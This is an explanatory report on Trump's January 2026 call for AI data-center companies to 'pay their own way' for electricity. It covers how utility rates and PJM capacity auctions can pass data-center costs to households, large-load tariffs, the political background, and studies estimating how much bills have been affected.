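# Trump's January 2026 demand that technology companies pay for their data centers' electricity

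## How data center costs can reach household electricity bills

On 12 January 2026 President Donald Trump wrote that the companies building data centers for artificial intelligence must "pay their own way", so that American households do not face higher electricity bills. Microsoft answered with a pledge the next day and OpenAI a week later. A data center is a large building full of computer servers and cooling equipment. Those that companies began developing in 2023 can draw hundreds of megawatts (MW) each. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) compares this to the consumption of the city of Cleveland. Developers have since started on campuses of a gigawatt (GW) or more. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

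Politicians of both parties now say that the companies should pay, but they agree much less about what the companies should pay for. Asked about the industry's promises in *Politicians scramble on data centers after putting their voters on the hook* (Levy, 2026), Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, called "fair share" "a pretty squishy term." The difficulty is partly technical, because a utility normally pools its costs and divides the total instead of working out what each customer costs it. A data center can add to that pool, or to market prices outside it, without the addition ever appearing on the data center's own bill.

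### Who sets the price

Households pay their bills to a utility, the company that delivers electricity in their area. For-profit utilities hold a monopoly from the state, so the state also controls their prices, through a state utility commission. In most states the governor appoints the commissioners; in ten, voters elect them. In a proceeding known as a rate case, the utility files its accounts and the commission decides how much money it may collect in a year. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

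revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × rate base) + taxes

The rate base is the value of the utility's plants and lines that customers have not yet paid off. The utility earns its profit on that value, so it can earn more by building more, with the commission's approval.

The next step is cost allocation, which divides the total among residential, commercial and industrial customers. In principle, each class should pay roughly what it costs to serve. The utility sorts its costs into categories, such as transmission, local distribution and energy, and splits each category by some measure of use, often each class's share of demand in the hours when the whole system is busiest. The resulting prices and conditions go into a tariff, which here means an approved price document, not an import tax. Martin and Peskoe stress that the principle leaves a lot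 of room for judgment. Experts disagree about which measure is right, no objective standard settles the matter, and the utility itself supplies most of the evidence.

How a utility gets its power depends on the state. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy E3 funded by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, distinguishes two models. In a vertically integrated state, one utility owns the power plants, the high-voltage lines and the local wires, and the state commission oversees all of them. In a wholesale-market state, the utility buys power from independent producers at prices set in a regional market. A grid operator runs that market and manages the transmission system, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry power over long distances. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator most central to the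 argument over data centers, serves about 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

Grid operators do not set household rates. They work under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that FERC, in a December 2025 order on PJM, affirmed states' exclusive authority over the terms of retail sales, the design of retail rates and the siting of power plants. FERC kept to that division in June 2026, when it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for serving very large users. It said then that it would guard against cost shifting (making one group of customers pay costs that another group caused) among transmission customers, such as utilities, and would leave it to the states to prevent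 cost shifting among retail customers. Households are retail customers, so only states can stop a utility from charging them for costs that its data centers caused.

When FERC approves a transmission or wholesale cost, the state commission must let the utility recover it from customers. Martin and Peskoe give the example of $5 billion in transmission projects that PJM approved in December 2023 because older power plants were retiring and data centers were growing fast, mainly in Virginia. Under a formula that FERC had accepted, PJM allocated half of the cost according to each utility's share of regional demand and the other half according to each utility's benefits as estimated in a computer simulation. About half of the total went to Virginia's utilities and about 10 percent to Maryland's. Under state formulas, Maryland's three investor-owned utilities assign an average of 66 percent of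 transmission costs to residential customers, so roughly $330 million would fall on Maryland households for lines needed partly because of Virginia's data centers.

One defense of this arrangement is that new lines make the grid more reliable for everybody, and PJM uses a simulation to try to measure who benefits. Martin and Peskoe accept that households may get some benefit, but they argue that PJM designed the formula for lines that serve the public broadly, and that it fits badly when a few companies create the need. The June 2026 orders did not end the dispute. In July, advocates for ratepayers (anyone who pays a utility's bill) from five states objected that FERC's order to PJM fails to address who pays for such upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The division between federal and state authority also limits what FERC can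 do. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for large users, including a proposal to cut back supply to those without matching new generation. FERC found that this proposal intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

### Four costs that a data center can cause

A new data center needs electricity generated every hour it runs, and it may need new power plants and lines. Its demand can raise the market price that every buyer in the region pays. If the company leaves or uses less electricity than it forecast, the utility may be left with stranded costs, which are the costs of plants and lines that have no customer to pay for them.

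Of the four costs, the electricity itself is the least disputed. A data center pays for the electricity its meter records or, in states with retail competition, often signs its own contract with a generator. A company can truthfully say that it pays for all the power it uses without settling who pays the other three costs.

The costs of power plants and lines can shift to other customers when a utility averages them across everyone it serves. In a hypothetical example, a utility's existing customers need 3,000 megawatts (MW) of supply, which costs $100 per kilowatt (kW) a year, or $300 million in all. A new data center needs another 1,000 MW, which costs $200 per kW a year, or $200 million, because new equipment has become expensive. The utility now has to collect $500 million a year for 4,000 MW. If it charges everyone the average price of $125 per kW, existing customers pay $375 million,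 which is $75 million more than before, although they use no more power. The data center pays its bill in full at the same price as everyone else, but that covers only $125 million of the $200 million it added to the utility's costs.

Suppose instead that the utility has spare capacity, so serving the same 1,000 MW adds only $50 million a year. The total is then $350 million, and the average price falls to $87.50. Existing customers pay $262.5 million, which saves them $37.5 million. The data center pays $87.5 million, or $37.5 million more than the cost it added, and the difference helps pay for equipment that existing customers would otherwise fund alone.

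Data centers can lower or raise other customers' rates, so both sides of the public argument have a reasonable case. Xie and colleagues expect average rates to fall when the new investment is modest and the data center makes fuller use of existing equipment. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that something like this happened on average across the United States from 2015 to 2024. Xie and colleagues see a growing risk of higher rates when utilities build well ahead of demand, when projects may shrink or move, and when new equipment costs far more than the old equipment customers are already paying for. Very large AI campuses tend to meet all three conditions. They also tend to connect directly to high-voltage lines rather than neighborhood wires, so the main costs to watch are generation and transmission.

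One remedy is for the commission to put very large users in a separate class and assign the new costs to that class instead of averaging them across all customers. In the invented example, the data center would then pay $200 per kW, and existing customers would go back to paying $300 million. The example states which costs the data center caused, but in a real rate case the commission has to determine them. A new line may relieve congestion for other customers, or the utility may have planned to build it anyway, so the parties dispute how much of its cost to assign to the data center. With a separate class, existing customers would also lose the savings in the reversed example unless the commission set the data center's price above the cost of serving it.

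### The market-price route

In wholesale-market states, a utility's generation costs follow market prices, which respond to total demand. In the basic energy auction that Beer and colleagues describe, generators offer power at various prices, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough for the hour. The most expensive offer accepted sets the price for all of them. Extra demand can bring a more expensive plant into use, and every buyer then pays that plant's price on every unit.

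Some regions, including PJM, also hold auctions for capacity, which is the ability to supply power when demand is highest. The grid operator pays generators that promise to be available, whether or not the grid ends up needing them. It buys enough capacity to cover the forecast peak plus a safety margin, all at one price, and customers pay for it through their utilities.

A second invented example shows the scale. Suppose a region buys 130,000 MW of capacity, and new data centers raise the price by $100 per MW-day (one megawatt, available for one day). Buyers then pay an extra $13 million a day, or about $4.7 billion a year. If the new data centers account for 5,000 of the 130,000 MW, they pay about $180 million of that yearly increase, and everybody else pays the remaining $4.6 billion or so.

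A special rate for data centers does not by itself keep their demand from raising household bills. The rate can make data centers pay the full cost of their own capacity and lines, but a household's utility still buys capacity in the same auction at the same higher price. Martin and Peskoe point out that a state commission could also allocate the higher market costs to data centers, but that commissions rarely do so. A commission could act only for customers in its own state, while the auction sets prices across a region. Lowering the auction price requires more supply or less demand at the peak.

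Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, used a model of the Texas grid to estimate how 371 announced data center projects, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030, would affect household electricity costs. Texas has no capacity auction, so the market effect there comes through energy prices. With 2023 weather and new gas plants allowed only at existing gas plant sites, residential costs in the model rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October. For a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that is about $16 a month. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68 percent of the increase (1.124 cents), and charges for new transmission accounted for 32 percent (0.520 cents).

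When Zhou and colleagues left data centers out of the formula that spreads transmission costs, the household's transmission charge rose from 0.520 to 0.747 cents, while the wholesale part of the increase stayed at 1.124 cents. The wholesale part would also have stayed the same under a rule that billed data centers for every new line, so households would still have paid about two thirds of the increase. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centers made a bigger difference, lowering the wholesale part to 0.463 cents. These results come from a model of one state under stated assumptions, and Zhou and colleagues say they are not forecasts of bills. Across five years of weather data, the total increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. The split should not be applied to PJM, but wholesale prices and transmission charges probably affect bills separately there too, because that separation follows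 from how the markets work.

The main disagreement is over how long such a price rise lasts. Beer and colleagues say these effects are often transitional because high prices attract new supply, but add that delays in permits and grid connections can hold that supply back. According to Xie and colleagues, a large data center takes 12 to 24 months to arrive in many cases, while new generation and transmission take three to seven years. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Levy he worried that technology companies could "simply outbid grandma for power" in the meantime.

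In a capacity auction, the grid operator buys capacity for a future year based on a forecast of demand. Xie and colleagues explain that an inflated forecast raises the amount the operator seeks and therefore the price, most sharply when supply is already tight. Forecasts of data center demand are easy to inflate because a company in a hurry may ask several utilities for service at once, and each utility may count the project in its own forecast. Households can end up paying for capacity to serve the same data center in several places, even if it is built in only one of them or not at all.

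### When the data center does not stay

A cost is stranded when a utility builds equipment for demand that never arrives. In the first invented example, this would happen if the utility spent the money and the data center never opened. If its costs are fixed, the utility would still need $500 million a year but could collect it only from its original 3,000 MW of customers. Their price would rise to about $167 per kW, and they would pay $200 million a year more than before for equipment they do not need, unless the commission made the utility's shareholders absorb some of the loss. Martin and Peskoe think commissions seldom do this, because rate regulation usually shields investors from such mistakes.

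The loss can also spread beyond the utility that built the equipment. When AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM, proposed long contracts to protect its customers in case planned data centers never opened, neighboring utilities objected that they would still be exposed. PJM divides some transmission costs among utilities according to their shares of regional demand. If AEP Ohio builds for data centers that never open, total regional costs rise without an increase in its share of demand, so its neighbors pay part of the added cost.

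White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* describes how FERC's June 2026 orders address this "no-show" problem. FERC wants whoever requests transmission service for a large user to sign a cost recovery agreement that includes a minimum financial contribution and is backed by security. The grid operators had filed their proposed reforms by mid-November, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Meanwhile, states provide most of the protection.

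### What a large-load tariff contains

States and utilities have mostly responded with large-load tariffs, which set prices and conditions only for very big users. One of these is the Wisconsin rate that later tested Microsoft's pledge. The firm Halcyon had catalogued 264 tariff filings for large customers by August 2026, according to Utility Dive. The details vary widely, but the main terms shift the risk of a wrong demand forecast from the utility's other customers to the company that made the forecast.

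Contract length matters because plants and lines take decades to pay off. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reviewed 55 large-load tariffs and frameworks. According to the American Public Power Association, they found that the median minimum contract is 12 years among tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five in earlier ones. Individual cases range from five years at Entergy Louisiana to 20 in a proposal by El Paso Electric. Many contracts also include a ramp, a period of several years in which the customer builds up to its full demand. A 12-year contract offers more protection than a five-year one, but if a line takes 30 years to pay off, somebody else may still have to cover the last 18.

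A minimum payment keeps money coming in when a data center uses less power than it reserved. Staff at Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a model tariff with a minimum demand charge of 80 percent, according to *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). Under that minimum, the invented data center, which reserved 1,000 MW in its own class at $200 per kW, would owe for at least 800 MW, or $160 million a year, even if its servers sat idle. Other customers could then have to cover $40 million, rather than the full $200 million they could face without the minimum. Some newer tariffs also address this gap with a "hold harmless" clause, which requires the data center to make up any shortfall between what it pays the utility and what it costs to serve.

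An exit fee applies when a company leaves before its contract ends. AEP Ohio's tariff sets a 12-year term, including a four-year ramp, and lets a data center leave after the fifth year if it pays 36 months of minimum charges, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025). Ameren Missouri lets a customer give up as much as 20 percent of its reserved capacity and charges a fee for larger reductions, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026). Whether a fee is high enough depends on what the utility can do with the equipment afterwards. Three years of payments may be plenty if another large customer is waiting nearby, but may fall far short if no one else needs the line.

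Collateral backs the other three terms, because a bankrupt company pays neither minimum charges nor exit fees. It can be cash, a bank guarantee or a parent company's promise to pay. AEP Ohio asks for either a credit rating of at least A- or collateral, and the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, takes a deposit of three times the customer's highest monthly bill. A company the size of Microsoft can easily meet such requirements, but collateral may be the most expensive term in the contract for a developer that has borrowed heavily to build one campus for one tenant.

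## What Trump said in January 2026

Trump made the demand in a post of about 150 words on Truth Social, his social network, at 6:38 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 12 January. *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 06:38 PM EST 01.12.26* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2026) reproduces it in full. Trump began by blaming his predecessor, Joe Biden, under whom he said the average household's utility bills had risen by more than 30 percent. He then wrote, "I never want Americans to pay higher Electricity bills because of Data Centers." He said his administration was working with major technology companies to "secure their commitment" and would have "much to announce in the coming weeks." Microsoft was "first up", he wrote, and would make "major changes beginning this week". The demand takes up half a sentence near the end, where Trump called data centers key to the AI boom but wrote that the companies building them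 must "pay their own way."

Taken literally, the promise to households covers any increase that data centers cause, including one that reaches households through a regional capacity auction. The requirement on companies is much vaguer, because Trump did not say which costs count as a company's own. Quartz's *Trump says voters won't fund AI's power binge* listed several things he could have meant. Data centers could pay a special, higher rate, or Microsoft could pay up front for particular grid upgrades, cut its use when the grid is strained, or generate power on its own sites. If a company pays for its own substation, households are spared that expense but not a rise in market prices. Cutting use at the peak may hold market prices down but still leave other customers paying for the substation.

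The post also had no legal force. Trump cited no statute, issued no order with it, set no deadline for companies to comply, and named no penalty for those that did not. The only timing he gave was that Microsoft's changes would begin that week and more announcements would follow in the coming weeks.

"Demand" may be a slightly strong word in Microsoft's case. Harney (2026), in *Trump says tech giants must bear cost of data center electricity*, noted that Trump was not specific about the company's changes. The article also noted that before Trump posted, Microsoft had announced an event for the day after his post, on questions including who should pay for AI infrastructure. Trump wrote that his team had been working with the company. So the White House probably already expected the plan that Microsoft published on 13 January.

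### "Build their own electric plants"

For the rest of the month Trump talked more about power plants than about bills. On 13 January he told the Detroit Economic Club that he was letting AI companies "build their own electric plants" and that they would sell any excess electricity "back to our country", according to Rev's transcript, *Trump at the Detroit Economic Club*. He promised approvals in two or three weeks. In the same speech he called affordability "a fake word by Democrats" and said he would soon announce more plans to bring it back.

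On 16 January his energy and interior secretaries joined 13 governors in a non-binding plan that urged PJM to hold an emergency auction in which technology companies would bid for long-term power contracts. Trump returned to his own idea on 21 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, saying that the country had "an old grid system" and that he had told the companies, "You can build your own electric-generating plants." In the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026), he said that they thought he was joking, and that most were choosing oil and gas and some were choosing coal. At a Cabinet meeting on 29 January he went further, saying of these projects, "we don't need the grid", as recorded in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Cabinet Meeting at the White House, 1.29.26* (2026).

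A data center that ran without the grid would be the clearest case of a company covering its own costs. It would need no new lines from the utility and would buy nothing in the regional power market, which would remove most of the ways its costs reach households. But Trump also wanted the companies to sell their spare electricity, which requires a grid connection. That connection again raises the questions of who pays for the line and who keeps power in reserve for when the company's own plant breaks down.

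Even if it is approved in two weeks, a new power plant takes years to build. Trump's estimate of the need also looks far too high. He said in Detroit that AI companies need twice the electricity the whole country now uses. According to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis that Quartz cites, data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and will use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

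Trump had proposed much the same policy a year earlier. In January 2025, also at the World Economic Forum, he promised to use emergency powers to approve power stations attached to AI data centers, so their owners "don't have to worry about a utility", Data Center Dynamics reported. He was then offering companies a way to avoid years of waiting for approvals. In January 2026 he added a promise to protect household bills.

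### Why January 2026

Electricity became more expensive during Trump's first year back in office. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' electricity price index rose 6.7 percent in the 12 months to December 2025. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, put the average residential price at 17.62 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2025, up 6.1 percent from 16.60 cents a year earlier. That adds about $10 a month to the bill for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. *Trump launches bid to tame electricity prices in the Northeast* (Colman and Siegel, 2026) reported that prices jumped by double digits in most parts of the country in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a national increase of under 7 percent, although prices rose much more steeply in some states than in others.

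Trump complained that utility bills rose 30 percent under Biden. Over four years, that is about 6.8 percent a year, which is about as fast as electricity prices rose in 2025. The comparison is rough, because a bill depends on how much power a household uses as well as on the price, and "utility bills" may include gas.

During the 2024 campaign, Trump promised to cut energy and electricity prices in half within 12 months of taking office, or 18 at the most. The 12 months ended on 20 January 2026, eight days after the post. Gasoline had become cheaper, as he often said that month, but electricity had become more expensive.

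In November 2025 Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia, two PJM states, after campaigns in which power bills were a major issue. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates. In Virginia, which has the most data centers of any state, Abigail Spanberger said that data centers should pay their fair share. Neither race was only about electricity, so it is unclear how many votes the issue moved. Still, Republicans seem to have concluded that it mattered to voters. Raw Story's *Trump floats a strange idea for lowering utility costs for Americans* connected the post to Democrats' recent wins on the cost of living, and reported that Republicans had been working behind the scenes to get Trump to talk more about affordability. Republicans had narrow majorities in Congress to defend in the November 2026 midterms.

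Meanwhile, people who lived near proposed data centers were organizing against them. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counted 20 projects worth about $98 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed between April and June 2025, more than in the previous two years. It found 53 active groups in 17 states over those three months. In October, Microsoft gave up plans for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after local opposition. The $98 billion is not a measure of lost investment, because it includes projects that were only delayed.

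The opposition came from both the right and the left, which made it awkward for Trump. Virginia Business' *Trump seeks to quell data center rebellion* (2026) describes conservative activists in Oklahoma petitioning to have officials fired for signing nondisclosure agreements with technology companies, while the NAACP and the Democratic Socialists of America campaigned against data centers from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a national moratorium on building them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, until recently one of Trump's best-known allies in Congress, had broken with him partly because he supported building more. Besides electricity, neighbors objected to the water that data centers use for cooling and the tax breaks they got from local governments.

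Trump appeared to be "recalibrating", according to Virginia Business, but only on who should pay for data centers' electricity. He still wanted the centers built as fast as possible. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up permits for energy projects, and he had signed orders to bring advanced nuclear reactors into use for AI. In the post, he credited data centers with keeping Americans "FREE and SECURE". He remained impatient with local opponents, writing on 31 August 2026 that the only reason for a community to refuse data centers was a wish to end up "backwards and poor", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The demand probably appealed to him in large part because companies paying their own way would weaken one of the main objections to building.

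### What a president can do about electricity rates

A president cannot set household electricity prices, because he can neither appoint state utility commissioners nor overrule their decisions. He cannot order a commission to put data centers in a separate customer class or to make a utility's shareholders pay for a power line that nobody uses.

Trump has more influence over wholesale electricity, though it is indirect. He nominates FERC's commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and his energy secretary can propose rules for FERC to consider. FERC must still decide on the evidence and within the Federal Power Act, which leaves retail sales to the states. FERC, not the White House, regulates PJM, so the plan of 16 January could only urge PJM to hold an auction.

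Trump has more direct authority over the supply of power. His administration can speed up federal permits, and in an emergency the energy secretary can order a power plant to keep running. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Cabinet on 29 January that the administration had stopped the closure of coal plants with 17 GW of capacity in the previous year. More supply can hold market prices down, but owners often close old plants because they cost too much to run, and customers' bills may rise to cover the cost of keeping them open.

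Congress could require data centers to cover certain costs, at least where federal authority reaches, but Trump did not ask for such a law in the post. He relied on persuasion, and a company may well listen to a president whose government issues permits it needs. However, households can enforce a company's promise only if it is written into a tariff or a contract. The voluntary pledge that technology companies made at the White House in March had the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought it likely unenforceable at the federal level. In July Trump had governors and electricity companies join the pledge, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Governors have more direct influence over electricity rates than he does, since in most states they appoint the commissioners who approve them.

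### Early doubts and the administration's answer

Some energy specialists doubted from the start that the demand would lower anyone's bill, though for different reasons. Liang Min, who directs Stanford University's Bits & Watts Initiative, told Plautz (2026) in *Trump wants data centers to pay for power* that "bills would go up even without data centers," because the grid needs work anyway. Utilities were already asking for more money to replace aging plants and strengthen old equipment, and those expenses would remain even if technology companies paid every cost they caused. Min thought the western grid had substantial room for data centers, and that their payments could help fund the repairs and lower other customers' rates. In his view, a rule that made each company pay only for its own costs could miss much of that benefit.

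Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a moratorium on new data centers, argued that because utilities profit by earning a return on what they build, it was "fanciful" to think that technology companies would pay all the costs and utilities would not recover the cost of lines. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a commission can assign the cost of a line to the customer that needs it and let the utility earn its return from that customer. Jones's argument that communities should not depend on "the goodwill of industry" is stronger, because in January Trump had asked only for goodwill.

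Others thought technology companies had always been willing to pay for power. The companies had been trying to secure it from every source they could find (Ma and Tang, 2026, *Trump says he'll make tech firms pay for power. They'd love to*). If electricity is scarce, a rich buyer's offer to pay more does not make it cheaper for anyone else until new plants open. Colman and Siegel reported that market analysts similarly doubted the 16 January plan would lower costs anytime soon, because new generation takes so long to build.

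Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, responded that the industry would work to ensure that data centers "continue to pay for the energy they use", which is the least disputed of the costs. In his statement, he welcomed the administration's attention to grid upgrades but made no commitment on new plants, new lines or market prices.

Critics said data centers raised electricity prices, but Wright argued for the administration that they could lower them. He had already called data centers the "best mechanism we have to reduce electricity prices", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says major tech companies will pay for AI data center power*, because more demand could spread the grid's costs over more units of electricity. *Energy Secretary Wright Defends Data Centers* (Mishra, 2026) reported that he told Fox Business in January that data centers were "not the cause"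 of rising prices and that companies such as Microsoft and Google "want" to pay to fix the grid.

The mechanism Wright described is real where a utility has spare capacity, but it reverses where the utility must build expensive new equipment. As evidence, he said that business-friendly Republican states, where companies had built most of the data centers, had avoided big price rises, while prices had climbed fastest in states that made it hard to build new capacity and where demand had stayed flat or fallen. But if the Republican states also made it easier to build power plants, the extra supply could explain their smaller price rises just as well as the data centers could.

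## How much data centers have raised other customers' bills

The evidence is mixed on whether data centers have raised household bills, as Trump's demand assumed and Wright denied. In PJM, data centers have pushed up the price of capacity, and customers there began paying the higher price in June 2025. Nationally, however, retail prices up to 2024 tended to rise more slowly in states where demand grew, and one study concludes that data centers lowered prices.

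### Rerunning PJM's auctions

The largest estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the private company that serves as PJM's independent market monitor. After a capacity auction, it recalculates the results with the same offers from power plant owners but one changed assumption, then compares the new total with what customers actually owe. Its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) used this method to test a maximum and minimum price that PJM had agreed with Pennsylvania's governor. The next part of the series, which the American Public Power Association summarized, removes existing and expected data center demand from PJM's forecast and attributes the whole difference in charges to data centers.

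Data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, or 38 percent, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent. Without data centers, customers would have owed $34.2 billion by this method, so data centers raised the total by 86 percent. The charges from the four auctions cover June 2025 to May 2029, and by December 2026 customers had paid about 18 months of them.

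PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that ended in May 2025 to $269.92 for the next year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The three auctions since then cleared at between $325 and $333.44, and temporary caps kept prices from going higher. The monitor's figures therefore probably understate what data center demand would have cost without the caps.

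A rerun gives a good estimate of what customers would have owed for capacity if the forecast had contained no data centers and everything else had stayed the same. It keeps the supply of power plants fixed, which is reasonable over such short periods. The first of the four auctions took place in July 2024 for a year that began in June 2025, which left no time to build anything large. A rerun is less reliable for estimating what would have happened if nobody had ever expected a data center boom. Owners would probably have closed more old plants, which would have pushed prices part of the way back up.

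The $6.3 billion is also more than other customers' share, because it includes what data centers pay for their own capacity. PJM bought 138,318 MW in the July 2026 auction. If data centers accounted for 10,000 MW of that, they would pay about $1.2 billion, and everyone else's extra cost would be about $5.1 billion. The split depends on how many of the data centers in the forecast open, because other customers also pay for capacity meant for those that don't. In November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had cut data centers from the forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise face billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

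The result of any rerun also depends on which other rules the monitor leaves in place. PJM (2024) raised this objection to an earlier set of reruns, arguing that the monitor had ignored some of its own recent recommendations and that the July 2024 auction would have reached the price cap across the region if power plants had been rated by a different method than the one FERC had approved. That dispute was not about data centers, but the objection applies to them too, because the same demand costs more when supply is already short.

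### Other causes of PJM's high prices

A competing explanation is that PJM itself is at fault. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that PJM underrates its existing power plants by about 4 GW, and so believed it was shorter of supply than it was. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose staff spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. In their view, the model gives plants too little credit for running more efficiently in cold air and for the winter protection that owners have added since Storm Elliott, which knocked out many plants in December 2022.

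Boswall and colleagues then applied their corrected plant ratings to PJM's supply and demand curves and estimated that customers would have saved $6.7 billion in the first of the high-priced auctions and $4.9 billion in the second, or about $12 billion in all. PJM would have bought only 14 MW less capacity in the first auction, a tiny share of the total. The saving is so large because PJM was buying on the steepest part of the supply curve. They also blame PJM for paying existing plants the same price as new ones, which they say no other capacity market in the world does.

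SemiAnalysis sells clients an energy model that comes with its reconstruction of PJM's model. The method is in an annex for subscribers, which makes the $12 billion figure harder for outsiders to check. The basic complaint is plausible, though. PJM has since changed its plant ratings, citing better performance in recent winters as one reason, according to Power Magazine. That suggests the older ratings were too low for some plants, but it doesn't show by how much.

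SemiAnalysis's $12 billion and the monitor's $29.4 billion should not be added together, and neither figure refutes the other. Consider a hypothetical region that needs 135,000 MW. Its cheap plants are rated to supply 132,000 MW at $120 per megawatt-day, and the next plants charge $270, so everybody pays $270. Data centers account for 5,000 MW of the demand, and the grid operator has underrated the cheap plants by 4,000 MW. Without the data centers, the region would need only 130,000 MW and the price would be $120. With correct ratings, the cheap plants could supply 136,000 MW and the price would also be $120. Either change would have prevented the whole $150 increase, so an analyst who tests only one of them will attribute the full amount to it.

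Beer and colleagues, whose study the data center industry funded, avoided this mistake by dividing the first big price jump among growing demand (mostly from data centers), changes to the auction's design, and plant retirements. According to New Jersey's investigation, data centers also raise prices indirectly. Investors hesitate to build power plants partly because nobody knows how many data centers will come, which restricts supply even as forecasts of data center growth raise demand.

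Capacity is also only part of the cost of power. PJM's total wholesale costs rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025, Utility Dive reported. Going by the article's percentages, electricity itself accounted for roughly $13.6 billion of the increase and capacity for about $8 billion. Bowring says data centers also raised energy and transmission costs, but Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) gives 2025 as an example of a year when natural gas pushed prices up. In August 2026 the monitor found that data center load had made up 9 percent of PJM's wholesale costs so far that year (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*), far less than the 46 percent of capacity charges.

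### States where demand grew and prices did not

Defenders of data centers most naturally cite a study that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle published in October 2025. It compares changes in retail electricity prices across states with possible causes, and includes case studies of particular states. It found that average national retail prices had roughly kept pace with inflation, though states differed widely (Brattle 2025). A later set of slides from Berkeley Lab, *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, puts the average price in 2025, adjusted for inflation, 3 percent above its 2019 level and 6 percent below its 2010 level.

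Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) developed the work into a journal article, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*. They found that prices after inflation generally fell in states where demand grew and rose in states where it shrank. Spending on local wires and transmission drove most of the recent growth in costs, while new power supply had been fairly cheap. Storm and wildfire damage also mattered in some states. These findings are close to Wright's argument. Having a lot of data center load did not seem to change the relationship between demand and prices.

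This is only a correlation. Low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them, since companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The average across all customers can also hide costs shifting from one group to another, and Plautz noted that households in the growing states did not necessarily see lower costs. The researchers treat PJM as an exception, and warned in their March 2026 slides that the past may not be a guide to the future there.

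*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, written mostly by economists at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, tries to isolate data centers' effect on electricity prices by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centers follow the cables, so states with longer planned highways tended to get more data centers. After adjusting for each state's population and economic output, the economists assume that the length of its planned highways affects electricity prices only through data centers.

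They estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5 percent, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. They calculate that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's rate by about 6 percent. Prices fall for the same reason as in the first section's example of a utility with spare capacity. Virginia fits this account, since its prices rose at about the average rate even though data centers use over 20 percent of its electricity. Prices rose fastest in California, which added few data centers for its size and spent heavily on wildfires.

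The direction of the effect is more certain than the 6 percent figure. That figure relies on an estimate for 2015 to 2024, and the estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, implying a reduction of about 3 percent. The economists found no effect on year-to-year price changes, and they suggest that the savings take time to appear. The highway plan also predicts data center locations only moderately well over the full period. States with long highways may differ from others in ways that population and output do not capture, such as how much cheap land they have for power plants.

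The data end in 2024, before PJM's customers paid the first of the high capacity prices, and that timing matters more for Trump's demand than any of the points above. The economists caution that long waits for gas turbines, transformer shortages, and tariffs on solar panels could make new supply more expensive than existing supply, which would reverse their result.

### Studies that find increases

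Other economists have looked at smaller areas and more recent years. In *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026) matched data centers to the utilities that serve the same territory. They then used the locations of fiber lines that existed before the AI boom to predict where data centers would be built during the national surge in construction. They found that ten additional data centers raised local electricity prices by 13 percent, and that a single very large facility raised them by 4 percent. Prices rose more for households than for businesses. They seemed to rise less in areas with surplus energy, which is consistent with the spare-capacity argument.

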